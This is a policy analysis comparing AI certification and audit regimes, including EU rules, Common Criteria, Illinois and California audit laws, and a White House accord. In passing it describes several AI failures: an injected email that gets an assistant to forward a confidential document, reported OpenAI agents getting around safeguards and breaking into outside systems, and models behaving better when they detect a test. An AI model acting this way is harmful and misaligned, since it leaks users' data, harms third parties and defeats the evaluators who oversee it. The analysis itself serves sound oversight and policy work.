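*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a specification for AI security from ETSI, one of the EU's recognised standards bodies. It could help protection profile writers decide what to require, but they would still have to turn its requirements into Common Criteria claims and tests.

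The EU's AI Act gives vendors a reason to want certificates. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices and recruitment tools, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, they must have measures against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to make a model fail. Under Article 42(2), as adopted in 2024, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets Article 15's security requirements if it has a certificate from a Cybersecurity Act scheme whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal.

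The presumption applies only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. A certificate for the assistant's encryption and access control would not show that the model resisted hostile prompts. It would not show that the assistant was accurate either, since the presumption concerns only cybersecurity. Huawei's certificates for MindSpore would not qualify, because they come from the Dutch national scheme.

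Pascu's *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity* (2024) gives an example that shows how little certification is available so far. A clinic rents a cloud platform to train a model that detects osteoporosis in X-rays, then sells the resulting tool to other clinics. The tool may count as a medical device and fall under the AI Act, while the platform in principle does not. Pascu suggests certifying the platform under the EU's planned cloud scheme, but the final draft of that scheme was still pending in 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework*. Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification* attributes the delay to procedural complexity and notes that the EU had adopted only the Common Criteria scheme since 2019.

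Germany has its own criteria for AI cloud services, called AIC4. The MindSpore website reports that a Huawei service for reading text in images met them. It says tests found that most such services performed poorly on altered images, and gives the example of a text-finding model that was only 66 percent accurate under attack. Huawei developed methods that recognised altered images with over 95 percent accuracy. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show how much Huawei's own service improved.

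### Certifying the development process

Because the model changes too often to certify each version, Patel considers two alternatives. One is to certify the process that produces the versions and evaluate a sample of them. The other is to certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel thinks that each would lose part of what a certificate now means and that neither is ready for use.

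Common Criteria evaluations already cover the development process to some extent. The Dutch certifier issues certificates for development sites as well as products, and Brightsight reused three site audit reports when it evaluated MindSpore 1.9. For an AI vendor, auditors could check who may change the training data, what tests a new model has to pass, and who can release it despite a bad result. Their findings would remain relevant after the model is retrained, unlike test results for the old weights.

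Aviation relies more heavily on this approach. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, evaluators under the aviation software standard DO-178C check a developer's work at four stages, looking for evidence that connects each requirement to the code that implements it. An AI vendor could not supply the same evidence for a learned model, because no particular line of code implements a requirement such as "do not reveal the secret". The value of such standards is disputed even for ordinary software, and one expert quoted in the paper called belief in their effectiveness "superstition, not science or engineering".

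A good process can also produce a bad product. Infineon's chips passed some of the strictest Common Criteria evaluations, which examine the developer's procedures, and still generated weak keys. Testing a sample of versions would catch some mistakes, but not reliably. If a vendor releases a new model every week and one model in a year has a serious fault, a laboratory that picks four a year has about an 8 percent chance of picking the faulty one. The vendor would probably have replaced that model several times before the laboratory finished testing it.

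Automatic tests could cover every version, but a vendor can train a model to pass published tests. A vendor that prepares for NIAP's published test of cipher suites has to make the suites work, which is what the customer wants. But a vendor that trains its assistant on 3,000 published prompts may teach it to refuse those prompts and little else. Even if the laboratory kept its prompts secret, the vendor's computers would receive them during the first test of an assistant that runs in the cloud. The laboratory would therefore need new prompts each time, which would make versions harder to compare.

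The European Commission's proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), may give process certification more support. Digital Watch reported beforehand that the Commission wanted certification to cover a company's overall risk management, including its governance and suppliers. According to Cullen International, certification under the proposal would remain voluntary unless another law required it.

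### Certifying a stable core

A core that contained the access control, encryption, update checks and logging could keep its certificate while the vendor retrained the model. Go's developers separated their cryptographic module from the rest of the language for a similar reason. Certifying such a core is the more practical of Patel's two alternatives, because laboratories already know how to test these functions.

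Customers may assume that the core's certificate also covers the model, much as buyers of encrypted USB drives overlooked the uncertified password program. A core is most useful if it limits what the model can do. For example, it might control which files the assistant can open and require the user's approval before the assistant sends money. The laboratory could test these limits without predicting what the model would write.

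Such limits cannot prevent every misuse. Suppose the core lets the assistant read and send e-mail for a user. An attacker sends the user a message telling the assistant to forward a confidential document, and the assistant does so. The core allows this because reading and sending are both permitted, just as the IBM 4758 released its keys through a sequence of permitted commands. A stricter core could require the user to approve every outgoing message, but users who have to approve dozens a day may stop reading them.

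## Outside auditors for AI developers: the laws and commitments of 2026

A government can require an audit of the company that develops a model instead of certifying every version of the model. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require such an audit, though only for the largest developers. California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits but did not require anyone to have one. Six companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes outside audits. The government does not choose the auditor in any of these arrangements.

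### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Governing reported that the bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, and that AI companies supported it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

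The audits apply to "large frontier developers". According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. California and New York use the same thresholds in their laws on frontier models, but neither law requires an audit.

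Each large developer must write and publish a framework that explains how it assesses and responds to catastrophic risks. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must also cover cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks of using the developer's models inside the company. The developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of crossing the thresholds.

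The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and examines its internal controls, the checks a company uses to make sure its staff follow its rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report. It also sends a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

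Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. According to Carahsoft, a technology vendor that sells to governments, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Most developers would probably worry more about an unfavorable published report than about the fine.

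### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for suspending or ending it.

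AB 1405 requires California to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with the state's AI rules. The first Illinois audits are due before then.

Both laws allow the developer to pay the auditor. SB 813 permits "reasonable market rates" but forbids any payment that depends on the outcome. The developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

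AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence (its successive versions are in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not judge systems they designed or operated. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter under audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law forbids them only to seek, negotiate or accept such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the developer the week after signing the report. This is a considerable gap because AI companies compete for the same few specialists.

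Licensed accountants can meet most of these rules by following their own profession's standards. They have long experience checking whether a company's controls work, but much less experience testing machine-learning models. Their professional code requires competence, so an accounting firm would presumably have to bring in specialists.

The auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The report must describe its limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, and the law protects the auditor's employees if they do so. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

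The legislature removed two important parts of SB 813 before passing it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have given developers strong reasons to seek a certificate and to find a lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit by a recognised standard is relevant evidence in court but does not decide the case.

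A later version would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two sets, one of minimum requirements for complying with the law and another of advanced safety standards. The enacted law has no commission. Instead, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and must draw on existing standards.

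### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It fits on one page and has four layers:

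1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

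The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text, including a remark that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The accord is voluntary for now (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to agree standards among themselves.

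In late October, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still described the arrangement as voluntary. It added that a new federal task force, announced on 4 October, would report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

In a separate commitment earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to have outside evaluators embedded in his company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator can see how staff react to a worrying test result, while a visitor has to reconstruct this from documents. But people who share an office for a year may find it hard to write a damaging report about each other. Much depends on who can remove the evaluator and whether the evaluator may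 publish without the company's consent.

The table compares the two states' laws with the accord.

| | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the auditor | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Company; method of selection left open |
| Pays the auditor | Developer may, at market rates | Developer; fee may not depend on result | Left open |
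| Accredits the auditor | Government Operations Agency | Left open, but auditor needs proven expertise | Left open |
| Public body reviews the report | No; report goes to the developer | Two state offices receive a copy; review left open | No |
| Publication | Auditors' registration details; audit results left open | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Left open |
| Trigger for a new audit | None | Each year; change to a model left open | Left open |
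| Sanctions | Auditor can lose its registration or designation | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

California can discipline auditors who do poor work, but it cannot make a developer hire a good one. Illinois can fine a developer that has no audit, but it keeps no register of auditors and so cannot remove a careless one. A developer working in both states may in practice use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, though neither law requires this.

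### Who tests frontier models now

Governments and private groups already test some models, mostly by agreement with the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to NIST, which also helps run FIPS 140.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the American government a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The framework is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity and national security. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) compares it with the voluntary testing commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

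A month is enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time for an open-ended search. Roche took far longer to find the timing leak in Infineon's chips. A developer loses money every week a finished model waits, so either figure is a compromise, but the shorter one gives testers less chance of finding something unexpected.

The government has not published the rules for this testing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August on a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies, and on complaints from smaller developers about the secrecy. The test questions have to stay secret so that developers cannot train models on them, but the government could publish which models it wants to test, how long testing takes and what happens after a bad result. NIAP publishes its tests, so a small vendor can prepare on the same terms as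 a large one.

The best-known private evaluators include METR, a research non-profit; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models; and Irregular, which specialises in security. In the summer of 2026 METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR went through the evidence using an OpenAI model from the same family as the one that had taken part in the attack. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR the credits for this work, worth about $400,000, for free.

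The credits alone were worth about as much as a whole Common Criteria evaluation. Unlike a fee, they could not be used to pay salaries. But without them METR would have had a smaller investigation or a large bill, and OpenAI was free to refuse. This makes METR dependent on the company in a way that a ban on cash payments would not prevent. The choice of model also has a drawback, because two models from one family may overlook the same things. Using a competitor's model would have meant sending OpenAI's internal records to the competitor. A model with downloadable weights, running on METR's own computers, would avoid both problems, though it might do the work less well.

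This shows that independence in this field depends on more than who pays the evaluator, though it doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI. An evaluator needs the developer's model, its records and often its computing power, and the developer controls all three. In Common Criteria, by contrast, the vendor hands the product to the laboratory, which tests it on its own premises. The Next Web compares METR's position with that of 60 independent experts whom Europe, not a developer, appointed in June.

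Evaluators' competence matters as well as their independence. In 2026, agents at OpenAI got around safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems, according to MLex (2026). An evaluator who sets up such a test badly could cause the same harm.

### The dispute over private auditors

Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, argued that AI needs more oversight as the public learns about its possible dangers, according to CIO Dive. Until now, companies could arrange outside testing, but the testers didn't have to meet any standard. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their procedures work, and compares it with the audits that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms.

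The most convincing argument for audits is that a developer can publish an excellent safety framework and then ignore it in the rush before a release. Reading the framework will not reveal this, but someone with access to the test records, the dates and the staff has a fair chance of finding out, even if they can't predict what the model will do.

Supporters also compare AI audits with financial ones. At a hearing on AB 1405 in July 2025, the head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI rules, argued that business could not work without audited accounts, according to an automated summary by Citizen Portal that may not give the exact wording. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors check figures against detailed accounting rules, and in the United States a public board has inspected the auditors of listed companies since the scandals at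 Enron and WorldCom. AI auditors do not yet have such detailed rules, and neither state has created such a board, which weakens the comparison.

Industry groups opposed the California bill, AB 1405. The Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to the state Senate against it. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality, and warned that a register without them would create distrust. The Chamber was right about the lack of standards, and the enacted law only partly addresses it. Registered auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The register must also include a statement that registration is not an endorsement, although customers may overlook this, as they did with certified USB drives.

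The Chamber's conclusion is weaker. Auditors are unlikely to develop good standards without auditing anyone, and Common Criteria laboratories had evaluated products for more than a decade before NIAP replaced the assurance levels with fixed tests. It would make sense to start with a few large developers and improve the rules as results come in. MLex's commentary likewise describes the California laws as groundwork for later requirements.

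AI companies' support for the Illinois law is harder to interpret. They may believe that audits will make AI safer, or prefer one predictable rule to a different one in each state. They may also expect to pass without much trouble. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the White House accord "a significant positive step", but the accord has no sanctions, so praising it carried little risk. The companies' support does not count against the Illinois law, but it suggests that they do not expect the law to stop them from releasing their models.

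### Comparing the audits with IT certification

As with the payment terminals, a laboratory is under commercial pressure when its customers can leave. That pressure is likely to be greater for AI auditors because they have so few customers. If ten developers share five auditors, an auditor that upsets one developer may lose half its income from these audits. FIPS 140 laboratories averaged about ten modules each in process in September 2025, so losing one vendor would usually hurt them less.

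A small market also makes shopping for a lenient auditor more visible. Hardly anyone notices which laboratory tested a firewall, but if one of the ten developers replaced a respected auditor with an unknown one after a critical report, journalists and rival companies would probably ask why. This check works only if the public knows who the auditors are and can read enough of their reports to compare them.

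The scope of an audit presents the same problem as the security target. The Illinois law fixes the topics that a framework must cover, but the developer writes the commitments. Compare two ways of dealing with hacking:

- "We assess serious cyber risks before releasing a model."
- "We do not release a model that takes over our simulated company network in more than 5 of 100 attempts."

An auditor can confirm the first commitment from the minutes of a meeting. To confirm the second, the auditor has to get the test results and check that the simulation was realistic, and may find that the company broke its promise. A developer that makes the vaguer commitment is therefore less likely to fail its audit, and Windows 2000 earned its certificate in much the same way.

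NIAP itself wrote the requirements for firewalls. No government has done the same for frontier developers, and experts still disagree about what level of danger should stop a release. California's abandoned commission could have started writing such requirements. Under the accord, the companies will write the standards. Vendors also help write Common Criteria protection profiles, but governments have to endorse a profile before it counts.

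Findings about a company's procedures can outlast a particular model, but they can still go out of date between annual audits. A developer that passes in January and stops running a test in February may not see an auditor again for eleven months. The Illinois law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger. The EUCC goes further, because a newly discovered flaw can lead the certifier to review the certificate. Illinois could similarly require an extra audit after a serious incident.

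Auditors also tend to look for problems that people already know about. Every control in a company may work as designed while the model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody tests for. Infineon's chips likewise passed their evaluations with a leak that no laboratory had noticed. Audits are better at catching organisational failures, such as a skipped test, an ignored warning or too many employees with access to the model's weights. These failures are serious at an AI company, and most IT certification hardly covers them.

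Models may also detect that they are being tested, a problem with no good parallel in IT certification. A firewall behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the office unless a programmer makes it behave differently, as someone apparently did with the encryption code in the Tuya phone app. A model could learn in training to behave better when a prompt looks like a test, without anyone at the company intending it. The auditor's results would then be accurate but a poor guide to how the model behaves with customers. Comparing the tests with a sample of real conversations would help, but it would give the auditor access to private messages.

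The shortage of reviewers that slowed down FIPS 140 should not arise with yearly company audits. If Illinois covered ten developers, its officials would receive ten reports a year, whereas the CMVP's small staff issued more than 30 certificates a month in early 2026. A handful of qualified readers could therefore question each AI auditor in detail, but the law does not currently require anyone to do so. The lack of a required review is the weakest point of the Illinois arrangement, because the certifier's review is the main safeguard against lenient laboratories in both IT schemes. If a state instead required a review before every new model, a queue could form quickly, and a wait as long as the CMVP's would be much harder to justify for products that developers replace several times a year.

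The people at risk are different too. A company that buys a bad firewall suffers when the firewall fails, so it has some reason to look beyond the certificate. The Illinois law is about catastrophic risks, and most victims of a catastrophe would never have bought anything from the developer. Cardholders were in a similar position with payment terminals, which led Murdoch and colleagues to question whether manufacturers should choose the laboratory. That reasoning applies more strongly to AI developers.

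### Changing who chooses, who pays and who checks

Each year, a public body could assign every developer an auditor drawn at random from a list of qualified firms with no conflict of interest. If five firms were eligible, a developer hoping for a particular lenient one would have a one in five chance of getting it in any given year, and a one in 125 chance of getting it three years in a row. Auditors would also have no reason to please a developer in order to be hired again.

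A new auditor needs weeks or months to understand how a company trains and tests its models. Drawing an auditor from the list every year would waste much of that knowledge and spread commercial secrets among more firms. Assigning an auditor for three years would reduce both problems but leave a careless one in place for longer. The list also has to contain enough competent firms, and it is not clear that five exist.

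Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their auditors directly. A 0.1 percent levy on the revenue of ten companies, each earning at least $500 million a year, would raise at least $5 million a year. If every audit needed as much computing as METR's investigation, the computing alone would cost $4 million. The levy would then have to be higher if all ten companies were near the minimum revenue, but several are much larger.

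Pooling audit fees in a fund achieves little if the developer still picks the auditor, because the auditor depends on the developer for its next job. If someone else chooses the auditor, pooling stops a developer from withholding payment during a dispute over the findings. It is hard to decide how much auditing is enough. A developer that pays for its own audit has a reason to keep the cost down, and sometimes spends too little. A fund's managers would be spending other people's money, so they might order long audits that find nothing, or let the developers who finance the fund influence its budget.

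A government institute could also choose two of the ten audits at random every year and test the same claims itself. An auditor with two customers would then have about a 38 percent chance of having at least one audit checked in a year, and about 76 percent over three years. That would be a stronger deterrent than the EUCC's 4 percent sample, especially since the EUCC sends its checks back to the original laboratory.

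The institute would need secure access to unreleased models and staff who could earn more at the companies they examine. It might also lose some goodwill. Developers now let government testers in voluntarily, partly because those testers do not decide whether to punish them. If a test could end in a fine, some developers would offer less help, and the law would have to require access that today depends on agreement.

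Publishing the reports would be cheaper, and Illinois already requires a redacted version. Full publication could help criminals if a report explained how to get past a safeguard or steal a model's weights, and it would expose trade secrets. Developers could also use these dangers as an excuse to remove whatever embarrassed them. SB 813 has a sensible rule for the yearly reports that auditors submit about their own methods. Anyone who redacts information must describe what kind it was and why they removed it, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years. A state could apply the same rule to the audits themselves. It could also require developers to publish the auditor's list of what the audit did not cover and what access the auditor did not get. AB 1405 already requires auditors to write this list, and it would seldom contain a trade secret.
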